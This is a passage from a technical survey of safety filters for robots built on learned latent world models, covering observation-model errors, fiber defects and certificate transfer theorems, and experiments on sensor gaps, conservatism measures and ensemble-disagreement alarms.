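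The theorems on imperfect models assume that the observation model is exact. If the sensor produces a reading that no state in the support could cause, the update removes every state, and the shield has no entry for an empty set. A filter that only checks whether an action is safe for every state in the support would then approve any action, because it has no states to check. The filter therefore needs to treat an empty support as an alarm and switch to a fallback that does not depend on the support. The alarm may come too late, since the model could have been wrong for many steps before a reading exposed the error.

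An incorrect reading that removes only the true state goes undetected. Suppose the model assumes that a camera never confuses the left and right lanes, but the camera once reports an obstacle in the left lane when the obstacle is in the right lane. The support shrinks to the wrong state, and if later readings are ambiguous, the update cannot restore the true state.

Engineers can prevent this by including camera errors in the model, but then a reading of "left" no longer rules out an obstacle on the right. Even after a thousand identical readings, the support contains both states, so the filter must brake as if it had no camera. A filter that uses probabilities can still gain information from these readings. If the two lanes are equally likely at first and the camera is wrong 1% of the time, with independent errors, three readings of "left" reduce the probability of "right" to about one in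 a million. If the errors instead always occur together, for example because of dirt on the lens, the probability of "right" is still about 1%, roughly 10,000 times higher than the filter has calculated.

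## Filtering on a learned latent state: when a certificate carries over

An error radius and a belief support both require a list of state variables, and for some tasks nobody can write one. Suppose a robot arm must pick up an open bag of small candies without spilling them. A full state would include the position of every candy and the shape of the bag. A person can easily spot spilled candies in a photograph but would struggle to write a formula for a spill. Engineers therefore train an encoder to compute a latent state z from camera images, and build the safety filter on z.

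### How a latent safety filter is built

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced this design. Building such a filter takes four steps:

1. Record the robot's observations and actions, including runs that end in failure.
2. Train a world model on the recordings. Its encoder computes z from the current observation and the model's previous prediction. Its dynamics model f_z predicts the next latent state from z and the action u.
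3. Have people label the recorded images as failures or non-failures, and train a classifier l̂(z) to be positive for non-failures and negative for failures.
4. Use reinforcement learning to solve the discounted safety Bellman equation, with l̂ in place of the safety margin and f_z in place of the robot.

Training in this last step takes place "in imagination", using only latent states that the dynamics model generates. It produces the value function V̂ and a backup policy. In use, the filter predicts the next latent state under the proposed action and passes the action if V̂ is above a threshold there. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. The robot never has to spill candies during reinforcement learning, but the recordings must contain some spills, and these must be visible in the images.

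The user can also define the failure set while the robot is in use. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies an image of a situation to avoid, and the filter treats every latent state too similar to the encoded image as a failure. To prepare the filter for this, training uses randomly chosen recorded images as constraints.

Switching to a backup policy can prevent a failure but also keep the robot from completing its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) tested a switching filter on a real robot arm with the candy bag. The filter prevented every spill in 60 runs, but the arm lifted the bag in only 38% of them. They attribute part of the problem to the classifier, whose output jumps from one extreme to the other at the edge of the failure set. This leaves the value function nearly flat elsewhere, so the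 filter cannot rank two accepted actions by safety.

Their alternative uses the value function as a control barrier function and picks an acceptable action close to the proposed one. They make the value function smoother by penalizing steep changes in the classifier's output between safe and failed latent states. They also take half of the reinforcement-learning data from the task controller, because a value function trained only on the backup policy's cautious actions is unreliable for other actions. With both changes, the arm lifted the bag without a spill in 80% of runs.

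The paper acknowledges that such a filter has no formal guarantee, because the encoder, the dynamics model and the value function are all learned. Even if someone proved that the filter keeps the latent state z out of the latent failure set, the robot could still fail, either because the latent model predicts z wrongly or because z omits something that safety depends on.

### Fibers and the induced safe set

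An encoder E usually maps many physical states to the same latent state. The set of all states mapped to z is the fiber of z:

E⁻¹(z) = {x : E(x) = z}.

For example, suppose a vehicle must not overheat, and its encoder keeps the position but drops the temperature. The fiber of a position then contains states at that position with every possible temperature. A filter that uses only z makes the same decision for all of these states.

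An encoder's fibers are fixed once it is trained, so even accurate sensors cannot shrink them the way an observation shrinks a belief support by ruling out some of its states.

Lutkus and colleagues define the induced latent safe set as the latent states to which the encoder maps no unsafe state. One unsafe state therefore excludes every state that the encoder maps to the same latent state. In the example, the set contains only the positions at which the vehicle can never be too hot. If the vehicle could be too hot at every position, the set would be empty.

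### The margin for latent-model error

Lutkus and colleagues ask what a barrier function B(z), which an engineer has verified on the latent model, guarantees for the physical system. They measure the latent model's error by the largest difference, over all states in the region of interest, between the true rate of change of z and the predicted one. In symbols, if F(x) is the velocity of the state under the filter,

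|∂E(x)F(x) − f_z(z, u)| ≤ γ,

where f_z now gives a rate of change and ∂E(x)F(x) is the rate at which z really changes as x moves.

Let L be an upper bound on the size of B's gradient. An error of γ in the motion of z can then change dB/dt by at most Lγ. If B satisfies the barrier condition dB/dt ≥ −αB on the latent model, the real system satisfies

dB/dt ≥ −αB − Lγ.

The set of states with B ≥ −Lγ/α is therefore invariant, as it is for a learned barrier that falls slightly short of the barrier condition at every step. If every latent state in this set lies in the induced latent safe set, the physical system never becomes unsafe.

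In the example, two vehicles must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The full state has six variables, but the encoder keeps only three: the two components of relative position and the heading of the controlled vehicle. A disturbance of up to 1 acts on that vehicle, and the latent model ignores it, so γ = 1. The barrier is the distance minus a constant, so L = 1. With α = 2, the margin is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the filter enforces a minimum distance of 5. In a simulation with the disturbance pushing the vehicles together at full strength, the controlled vehicle still reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5 units to the other vehicle.

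Lutkus and colleagues designed this encoder by hand. Whether the vehicles are too close depends only on their relative position, which the encoder keeps, so it never maps a safe state and an unsafe state to the same latent state.

With a learned encoder, the model error alone can be too large for the guarantee to carry over. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) compressed the 16 state variables of a simulated quadrotor with a hanging load into eight latent ones. The largest model error they measured was 2.46. Subtracting L times this error from the allowance built into the filter gave a negative number for each of the three barrier functions, so the guarantee did not carry over. Their filter, which evaluates each barrier at the worst state within the bounds of the estimation error, still got the quadrotor through a gate in all five test runs. A filter that used only the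 estimate succeeded in one of five.

*On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) describes a related method that needs no encoder. The method transfers barrier functions from one system to another using simulation functions, which bound the difference between the two systems' outputs.

### An exact latent model that misses the failure

Reducing γ to zero does not solve the problem, as Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show with a system of two variables:

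dx₁/dt = u + c x₂

dx₂/dt = b x₁ − a x₂

The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, so z = x₁. One can think of x₁ as a vehicle's position and x₂ as how far its battery is above its normal temperature. The constant a is now the rate at which the battery cools, not a braking rate. If a is negative, the battery heats itself, and x₂ grows exponentially. The constant c is the effect of the temperature on the vehicle's motion. The safety margin is

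l(x) = 1 − x₁ − k x₂,

with k > 0, so both moving forward and heating up reduce it.

Let c = 0, a = −1 and k = 0.5, and let the controller always choose u = 0. The latent model dz/dt = u is then exact, so γ = 0. B(z) = 1 − z satisfies the barrier condition for every rate α, because z is constant and B therefore stays at its positive starting value.

Two runs both start at x₁ = 0. In the first, x₂ starts at 0 and stays there, so the true margin is always 1. In the second, x₂ starts at 0.1 and grows as 0.1eᵗ, so the true margin is 1 − 0.05eᵗ. It reaches zero after about three seconds and −6.4 after five, and keeps falling without limit. In both runs, z is 0 and B is 1 at every moment.

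No monitor that uses only latent states and actions can distinguish the two runs. The motion of x₁ depends only on u, and u depends only on z. Since z starts at the same value in both runs, the histories of z and u are identical. A monitor that raises an alarm in the failing run therefore also raises it in the safe one, however much of the history it uses.

This applies to monitors that compare predictions with observations. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next observation, and make the filter more cautious as this distance grows. In one of their simulations, a car enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The prediction error rises, and the filter steers the car away from an obstacle in time. The method works in this simulation because the extra speed shows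 in the images, but in the two-variable system the prediction error is zero throughout both runs.

A different barrier function would not help either. Mootz and colleagues call a function B a certificate if B(E(x)) ≤ l(x) at every state the system can reach, so that a non-negative B always means a non-negative margin. The reachable states with z = 0 have arbitrarily negative margins, so no finite value of B(0) is low enough. The theorem of Lutkus and colleagues still holds but does not apply here, because every fiber contains an unsafe state and the induced latent safe set is empty.

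### Three conditions for impossibility

The example combines three properties:

- The hidden variable never affects the latent state.
- The hidden variable is unstable, so small differences in it grow.
- The safety margin has no lower limit among the reachable states on a fiber.

If c is not zero, the temperature affects the vehicle's motion, and a monitor can infer the temperature from how z changes. If a is positive and x₁ stays within bounds, x₂ stays within bounds too, so a filter can allow for its worst value.

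To show that the lack of a lower limit matters as well, Mootz and colleagues change only the safety margin, to

l(x) = 1 − x₁ − k tanh(x₂).

Because tanh levels off at 1, heat can now reduce the margin by at most k, as if a fully damaged battery could get no worse. B(z) = 1 − z − k therefore never exceeds the true margin. With k = 0.5, a filter that keeps z at or below 0.5 keeps the system safe, even though x₂ is still hidden and grows without limit.

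### The fiber defect

When a certificate does exist, it must allow for the variation in safety along each fiber. Mootz and colleagues pick one reachable reference state x_z on each fiber and define the fiber defect as the largest drop in the margin from that state:

D(z) = max over reachable x with E(x) = z of l(x_z) − l(x).

If there is no largest drop, we use the least upper bound instead of the maximum. States safer than the reference do not count. Let D without an argument be the largest defect on any reachable fiber.

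Their transfer theorem assumes that B satisfies the barrier condition on the latent model, that D is finite, and that B(z) ≤ l(x_z) at every reference state. If the system starts with B ≥ −Lγ/α, then at every later time

l(x) ≥ l(x_z) − D ≥ B(z) − D ≥ −(Lγ/α + D).

The steps follow from the definition of the defect, the assumption about the reference states, and the result of Lutkus and colleagues. Training a barrier does not enforce B(z) ≤ l(x_z), so the designer has to ensure it. Without this condition, the theorem gives no bound on the true margin.

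The floor −(Lγ/α + D) is zero or negative, so the theorem alone only limits how unsafe the system can get. To keep the system safe, the designer can subtract Lγ/α + D from the barrier. If Lγ/α is 0.5 and D is 0.4, the filter enforces the barrier condition for B − 0.9. Model error can push B − 0.9 down to −0.5 at worst, so B stays at or above 0.4 and the true margin is at least 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The designer must verify the barrier condition again for the shifted function, because the machine now has to be able to stop at a different boundary.

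Dropping a variable can also make a margin necessary without causing any defect. Suppose an encoder keeps the braking car's distance and speed but drops the road's grip. All states on a fiber then have the same distance to the wall, so D is zero when distance is the safety margin. The missing grip increases γ instead. Under full braking, the car slows at 5 m/s² on one road and 2 m/s² on another, so any single prediction of its deceleration is wrong by at least 1.5 m/s² on one of them.

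### A worked case

Mootz and colleagues return to the two-variable system with c = 0, b = 1, k = 0.5 and u = 0, starting from x₁ = 0.5 and any x₂ between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent state stays at 0.5, so B(z) = 1 − z also stays at 0.5. The hidden variable moves towards 0.5/a if a is positive.

For a = 0.8, this resting value is 0.625, so x₂ never exceeds its largest starting value, 0.8. At the reference value x₂ = 0, the margin is 0.5, and the defect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The model is exact, so the true margin is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The true margin equals 0.1 at the start of the run with x₂ = 0.8, so the bound is tight. The table shows what happens when the hidden variable decays more slowly.

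| Decay rate a | Barrier reading | Upper limit of x₂ | Fiber defect | Floor on the true margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | 0.5 | none | infinite | none |

The barrier reading gives no hint that the system has become unsafe.

In larger systems, nobody can find the worst state on each fiber by inspection, so Mootz and colleagues bound the defect from the dynamics. Suppose the hidden variables start within a distance V₀ of zero, any difference between two hidden states shrinks at a rate of at least a, and the rest of the system pushes the hidden variables away from zero at a speed of at most κ. The hidden variables then stay within V₀ + κ/a of zero, so two states on a fiber are at most twice that distance apart. Multiplying this maximum separation by the steepest slope of the margin along a fiber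 gives a bound on the defect. For a = 0.8, V₀ is 0.8, κ is 0.5 and the steepest slope is 0.5, so the bound is 0.5 × 2 × (0.8 + 0.5/0.8) = 1.425, more than three times the true defect.

### A test for linear systems

For linear systems, an engineer can check whether a certificate is possible before training a controller or a barrier. Let dx/dt = Ax + Gu, with latent state z = Cx, where A, G and C are matrices. A direction d is permanently hidden if Cd, CAd, CA²d and so on are all zero. Two states that differ by such a d will always have the same latent state. They therefore receive the same actions, and the difference between them grows or shrinks according to A alone.

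Suppose the safety margin is l(x) = w·x plus a constant. Mootz and colleagues call it safety-detectable if w·d = 0 for every permanently hidden direction d along which differences grow. The system may have unstable hidden variables, as long as the margin does not depend on them. Ordinary detectability is stricter because it allows no unstable hidden variables.

If the margin passes this test, the fiber defect is finite, and every barrier that meets the other conditions of the transfer theorem carries over with a finite loss. If it fails, no continuous certificate exists. The proof uses a run x(t) and two others that start slightly to either side of it along a growing hidden direction. All three have the same z(t), but the margin of at least one neighbour falls further and further below that of x(t). A certificate would have to stay below all three margins, but a continuous function of z cannot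 do this if z stays in a bounded region, because the function is bounded there.

The result requires the starting states and the visible part of the motion to be bounded. The impossibility half also requires the set of starting states to contain a small ball around some state from which the margin does not grow without limit. The result does not cover hidden variables that neither grow nor shrink by themselves, because even a steady push can make them grow without limit, as happens in the table at a = 0.

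In the two-variable system, x₂ is permanently hidden exactly when c = 0, and differences in x₂ grow when a < 0. The margin depends on x₂ whenever k ≠ 0. The test therefore fails exactly when c = 0, a < 0 and k ≠ 0.

A cart that balances a pole is one of the borderline cases. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on its angle, its angular speed and the force on the cart, but not on the cart's position or speed. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed can therefore have an exact latent model and support a controller that balances the pole. But if the cart must stay within 2 m of the centre of its track, no certificate exists on this latent state, because the cart can roll away at constant speed while the pole stays upright.

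Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with the same initial tilt. One cart started at rest in the centre of the track, and the other started 1.5 m from the centre, moving outward at 0.5 m/s. The latent states and prediction errors were identical throughout, but the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds respectively.

### Sixty learned encoders

Mootz and colleagues then trained 60 encoders to compress the four variables of the cart and pole into a latent state z with two variables. They used 40 recorded eight-second runs of an expert controller. All the encoders learned to predict how z moves and to let a simple controller imitate the expert. Half of them also had to let the cart's position be recovered as a linear function of z. These 30 encoders used the same random seeds as the other 30.

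The extra requirement did not make imitation worse, and it cut the typical error in the recovered cart position from 13.9 cm to 0.6 cm. The comparison excludes one of the 30 plain encoders, whose cart left the track. The other 59 encoders kept the cart on the track in every test run.

For each of the 59, they built a barrier from the recovered cart position and estimated the two terms in the transfer theorem. They call the estimated bound non-vacuous if the barrier's highest possible value exceeds the sum of these terms. Otherwise, the bound cannot show that any state is safe.

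| | Plain encoders | Encoders that keep cart position |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated model error γ, range | 0.23 to 2.27 | 0.38 to 3.49 |
| Estimated model error γ, average | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Average margin Lγ/α, with α = 4 | 0.195 | 0.345 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Non-vacuous bound, with α = 4 | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Model error would have been misleading, because it was higher on average for the encoders that supported a bound. The fiber defect separated these encoders from the others without overlap. For the plain encoders, the worst pairs of states had almost the same z, but one cart was near the centre and the other was about 1.5 m away.

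The barrier cannot exceed 1, so a defect of 0.8 leaves little room for the model-error margin. Changing the rate α affects only this margin. At rates of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the bound was non-vacuous for 3, 19, 29 and 30 position-keeping encoders, respectively, and for none of the plain encoders.

The cart behaved safely in the tests with all 59 encoders, so the result concerns what the theorem can show. The penalty is probably too large for the plain encoders, because their barriers had already been lowered to fit the states visited in the test runs, and the defect partly counts the same variation again. The concern is still real, as the excluded encoder shows. Mootz and colleagues adjusted its barrier to the four runs in which the cart stayed on the track, but the barrier was still 0.26 when the cart reached the edge in the fifth run.

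None of these numbers certifies an encoder, because they come from sampled states and both ways of estimating the defect can give too low a value. The study also did not build or test a safety filter. The encoders received the true physical state as input, and their training used the true rates of change and an expert with full knowledge of the state. An engineer with only camera images would need to obtain such data before repeating the procedure.

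### When a longer history helps

A filter that remembers past latent states can recover a hidden variable if that variable leaves a trace in them. In the two-variable system with c ≠ 0, rearranging the first equation gives

x₂ = (dz/dt − u)/c.

The filter has to estimate dz/dt from successive values of z and then divide by c, which magnifies any error when c is small. If the estimate is accurate to 0.05, the filter can determine x₂ to within 0.05 when c is 1, but only to within 5 when c is 0.01. How much history a filter needs as the trace weakens, and how much noise it can tolerate, are still open questions.

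If c = 0, a history of any length is compatible with every starting value of x₂. Giving the controller a memory does not change this, because identical histories still lead to identical actions. If the hidden variable is stable, however, the filter can wait for its possible values to converge. When a = 0.8, the starting values of x₂ span a range of 1.3, but after five seconds the possible values span only about 0.02. A filter that knows the equations can then predict x₂ accurately even though z contains no evidence about it.

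Whether a variable can be inferred from the history can also depend on the controller. In linear systems, if one sequence of actions reveals the difference between two states, every sequence does. The braking car is nonlinear, so if its controller never brakes firmly, the latent filter's history may contain no evidence of grip, however long that history is.

Retraining the encoder helps only if the observations contain the missing information. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) formalizes this by treating the sensor and the encoder as one map from states to latent states. Two states that produce the same observation lie on the same fiber for every encoder. For example, a machine whose colour camera cannot show a battery's temperature needs a different sensor. When an infrared image shows the temperature but the encoder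 drops it, a second encoder trained on safety labels can recover it.

The paper also notes that the fiber defect cannot rank encoders when the only data are "safe" and "unsafe" labels, because it equals 1 whenever a single fiber contains both. The paper instead counts how many safe transitions are grouped with unsafe ones.

The transfer theorem covers static encoders, which compute the latent state z from the current state alone, and it requires z to vary smoothly with that state. Many latent safety filters use recurrent world models, in which each latent state also depends on the previous one, and some of these models use discrete latent variables. Nobody has yet extended the theorem to these models.

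## Measured failures of latent safety filters, and repairs

No transfer theorem covers recurrent world models, so engineers have to find out by experiment what such a model's latent state leaves out. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy report two such experiments on a real robot arm. Each compared a world model trained only on colour images with one that also used a second sensor.

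### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

In the first experiment, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from exceeding 72 °C. An infrared camera shows the temperature directly, while a colour image shows at most that part of the wax has melted. The researchers recorded 180 runs in which an operator lifted the pan. They trained one world model on the colour images and another on both colour and infrared images, and built a switching filter on each. The task controller left the pan on the hotplate, so only the filter could prevent overheating. The filter that used infrared images lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. The colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20 trials.

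In the second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle was either empty or full of rice, and a spill of more than five visible grains counted as a failure. A colour camera shows a spill clearly, but before a spill, only a touch sensor on the robot's finger gives evidence of what is in the bottle. The training data consisted of 650 recorded motions, half of them with an empty bottle.

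The researchers then let a controller pour from a full bottle 50 times without a filter. For each spill, they recorded the probability of failure that the world model had predicted for the actions that caused it. The colour-only model had predicted a probability below 20% for more than half of the spills, compared with only one spill for the model with touch.

Kim and colleagues call the problem with the wax an estimation gap, meaning that current observations are not enough to tell whether the system is violating the constraint. They call the problem with the rice a prediction gap, because the failure can be observed once it happens but can't be predicted from earlier observations. Both differ from the uncertainty that a Kalman filter handles. The filter tracks uncertainty in its estimates of state variables that an engineer has listed, such as temperature, whereas a latent model trained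 on colour images may have no temperature variable.

An estimation gap can also cause a filter to learn the wrong behaviour. In one simulation, a vehicle's burn damage shows in colour images only after the vehicle leaves a hot region. The filter that used only colour images stopped the vehicle inside the region, where it overheated without any image showing damage. The filter with infrared images accelerated out of the region before the vehicle got too hot.

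### Two ways to find a gap

To detect estimation gaps, Kim and colleagues measure how much an observation X reveals about the safety label Y. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their difference is the mutual information,

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Dividing the mutual information by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty about Y that the observation X removes. The remaining uncertainty H(Y | X) is hard to compute for images, so the researchers train a linear classifier on the encoder's output. The average log loss of any classifier is at least H(Y | X), so subtracting this loss from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

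| | Colour | Second sensor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax: share of uncertainty removed | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |
| Wax: classification accuracy | 0.870 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| Rice: share of uncertainty removed | 0.962 | 0.221 | 0.968 |
| Rice: classification accuracy | 0.994 | 0.838 | 0.995 |

Accuracy greatly overstates how well a classifier can detect failures from colour images of the wax. If 10% of images come from failures, a classifier that always answers "safe" is 90% accurate but detects none of them. Balanced accuracy, which weights both labels equally, was 0.626 for the colour images, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

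By the same measure, there is almost nothing wrong with the colour images for the rice, because they show whether rice has spilled. Detecting a prediction gap requires testing the model's forecasts. Kim and colleagues give the world model three time steps of a recorded run and have it predict the rest of a 16-step sequence from the actions alone. They then check whether the failure classifier labels the predicted states correctly.

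On the wax task, the colour-only model wrongly predicted a failure in 15% of samples, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. In one of the colour-only model's errors, it predicted overheating even though the arm was lifting the pan. This may explain why the colour-only filter so often left the pan where it was, since reinforcement learning doesn't favour lifting in a model where lifting doesn't prevent overheating.

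On the rice task, the two models had almost identical overall F1 scores, 0.988 and 0.991 (1 means no errors). The difference appeared only in the samples on which the models disagreed, where the model with touch was right 75% of the time. An engineer who has only the colour camera cannot make this comparison, and could not detect the gap from the high overall score.

### Infrared images as a training target

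A robot may not need the infrared camera after training. Kim and colleagues also trained a world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared images. The new encoder's output still removed only 15% of the uncertainty about the label, because no training target can add information to a colour image. But the model's forecasts improved, with an F1 score of 0.943, compared with 0.899 for the model trained on colour images alone and 0.986 for the one that received infrared images.

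The filter built on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 80%.

The new filter, trained on infrared images but running on colour alone, was much less precise about when to lift than the filter with an infrared camera. It intervened at about 67 °C on average, with a standard deviation of about 4 °C. The filter with an infrared camera intervened at about 71 °C, just below the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. The model learned from the infrared target that lifting reduces the risk, which is enough to choose the right action, but it could not learn to read the temperature from a colour image.

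### Calibrating a filter that cannot see the rice

For the rice, Kim and colleagues calibrated the filter's threshold and left the world model unchanged. The filter simulates the next actions in the world model and accepts them if the highest predicted probability of a spill is below the threshold; otherwise, the arm stops moving. By the conformal lemma, a threshold set from the 50 recorded spills lets through a new spill with probability at most δ, if the new runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones. They chose δ = 0.12, which puts the threshold at the sixth-lowest probability the model had predicted for the 50 spills. This was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model, which had predicted such low probabilities for many real spills.

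They then tested each filter on 50 pours from a full bottle and 50 from an empty one.

| | Colour only | Colour and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle: pours allowed | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle: pours allowed | 18% | 60% |

Both filters allowed 7 spills in 50, close to the chosen level, but the colour-only filter did so by blocking 82% of the harmless pours.

The prediction gap explains why the filter blocks so many harmless pours. Before any rice falls, the camera image is the same for a full bottle and an empty one, so the model's predictions have nearly the same distribution for both. A threshold that accepts about 12% of the spills therefore also accepts only about 12% of the harmless pours. Calibration can limit how often the filter makes one kind of error, but it can't help the filter distinguish the two bottles. Even the filter with touch blocked 40% of the harmless pours, and an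 error rate of one spill in seven would be too high for most uses.

### How many safe actions a latent state forces a filter to refuse

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues define a measure of this conservatism that engineers can compute from recorded data before building a filter. The data consist of transitions, each with a latent state, an action and a label. The label is "hazard" if the backup policy could no longer prevent a failure after the action, and "safe" otherwise.

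Two recorded images almost never produce exactly the same latent state, so the method groups similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. For example, suppose there are three cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 20 |

Cells B and C contain 60 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 60%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards must refuse every transition in B and C, including 60% of the safe ones.

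The general proof is the same count. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. A filter that accepts no hazard must refuse every cell with bⱼ ≥ 1, so the share of safe transitions it refuses is at least

(sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells),

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells as well as on the encoder. In the example, a single hazard in cell B accounts for 50 refusals, and smaller cells might isolate it. The bound doesn't apply to a filter whose classifier can make different decisions within a cell. Overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size, but it does not predict the refusal rate of a finished filter.

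### Three places to use the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three common designs. In the first, engineers train the world model without safety labels and put a classifier on the latent state that the planner uses. In the second, they train the world model to predict safety labels too, so the planner and the filter share one latent state. In the third, they leave the world model unchanged and train a separate encoder for the filter on the safety labels alone.

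The test used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze. In each episode, a block occupied one randomly chosen cell. All three encoders received camera images that showed the block, along with the ball's position and speed. Each action was five pushes, and the backup policy was braking. An action was a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions. The researchers calibrated all three filters to accept at most 2% of hazards.

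They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it rejects the action in the hazardous scene and allows it in the safe one.

| | Planner's latent state | Jointly trained latent state | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
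| Hazards accepted | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Block hazards accepted | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Scene pairs separated | 0 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |

The filter on the planner's latent state met its 2% level overall but accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. Most hazards involved the walls, which are in the same place in every episode, so the filter could recognize those hazards from the ball's position and speed. This kept the overall rate low, and checking only that rate would not have revealed that the filter could not detect the block.

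The block was visible in the images, but the planner's encoder left it out. Moving the block changed the latent state by about a hundred-thousandth of the typical latent distance between scenes. The filter therefore made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116. The general reason, given by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Safe World Models*, is that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the agent needs to choose a safe action.

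Adding the safety labels to the world model's training changed little. The block still had little influence on the latent state, possibly because the label was only one of several training targets for that encoder.

The separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other two designs, and its advantage was larger at stricter levels. At the 0.2% level, it refused 28% of safe actions, while the others refused about 65%. At the 20% level, all three refused about 4%. The refusals reflect the quality of the classifier as well as missing information, since the same small classifier refused 26% of safe actions at the 2% level even when it received the true state, including the block's position.

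The differences between the designs were larger when a planner drove the ball towards a goal. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, and 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. With the filter on the planner's latent state, only 4% of episodes ended in a collision, but the planner reached just 39% of the goals because the filter kept stopping it. With the separate encoder, the planner again reached 72% of the goals, and 7% of episodes ended in a collision, mostly with walls. The results come from one maze and one world model, and the 2% level applies to random actions like those in the calibration data, not to the actions a planner proposes.

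### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Engineers can also try to correct a latent filter while the robot is working, partly because training data never cover everything. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images in which a simulated car never entered a certain failure region. When the model predicted a path into that region, the car in the prediction jumped to a safe place elsewhere. A filter trained on such predictions classifies the path as safe.

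Like Dyna-SAuR, their filter treats strong disagreement within an ensemble of networks as a failure, but these networks, usually five, predict the next latent state. If d is the disagreement about the latest transition and c is a threshold, the safety margin becomes

min{ l̂(z), κ(c − d) },

where l̂ is the failure classifier and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if d exceeds c. Reinforcement learning then produces a value function and a backup policy that avoid both. If even the backup policy's action causes too much disagreement, the robot can stop and ask for help.

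The method has to evaluate transitions instead of predicted states, because the imagined car ends up in a familiar place and its final state doesn't show that anything went wrong. In a test with the car, a version that measured only how familiar the latent state was detected 56% of the unsafe states, compared with 95% for the version based on disagreement.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold c by conformal calibration on held-out runs. This bounds the rate of false alarms, in which the filter treats a familiar transition as unfamiliar. It doesn't bound how often the filter misses an unfamiliar transition, because nobody has a representative sample of the situations that the data left out.

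In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The researchers tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| | No filter | Plain latent filter | With disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Successes | 58% | 68% | 72% |
| Neither | 1% | 1% | 8% |

The filter with disagreement intervened on 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the plain filter. On a real robot playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the plain filter and in 8% with the disagreement filter.

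The new filter's advantage shrinks as the training data improve. For a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, the researchers combined 1,000 expert runs with a varying number of random ones, some of which ended in a crash. With 50 random runs, the balanced accuracy was 0.84 for the plain filter and 0.93 for the new one. With 500, it was 0.97 for both.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

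Disagreement is a useful warning only if it stays high while the predictions are wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this on recurrent world models of the kind that many latent filters use. They trained models for four simulated control tasks, started predictions from unfamiliar states, and compared 50 predicted steps with what happened. The disagreement started high but quickly fell to the level of familiar states, while the predicted body positions moved further and further from the true ones.

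Their explanation is that the latent model pulls its predictions towards regions that are common in the training data, where the networks agree. In models that predict physical state variables, by contrast, predictions become unstable as errors build up, and the disagreement rises with the errors. Berger and colleagues describe the evidence for the pull as qualitative, but they measured the gap between disagreement and error in every task. The disagreement therefore has to cross the filter's threshold within the first few steps of a prediction, because later steps are likely to look normal.

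This method can miss a hidden variable even on the first step. In the rice experiment, full and empty bottles were equally common in the training data, so a full bottle is familiar. Each network would learn to predict the same mixture of pours that spill and pours that do not. The uncertainty then appears as noise within each network's prediction. Seo and colleagues deliberately subtract this noise from their measure of disagreement, because otherwise the filter would intervene too often in tasks that are merely unpredictable. They acknowledge that the prediction for a familiar transition can still be wrong.

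### Adjusting the threshold after each step

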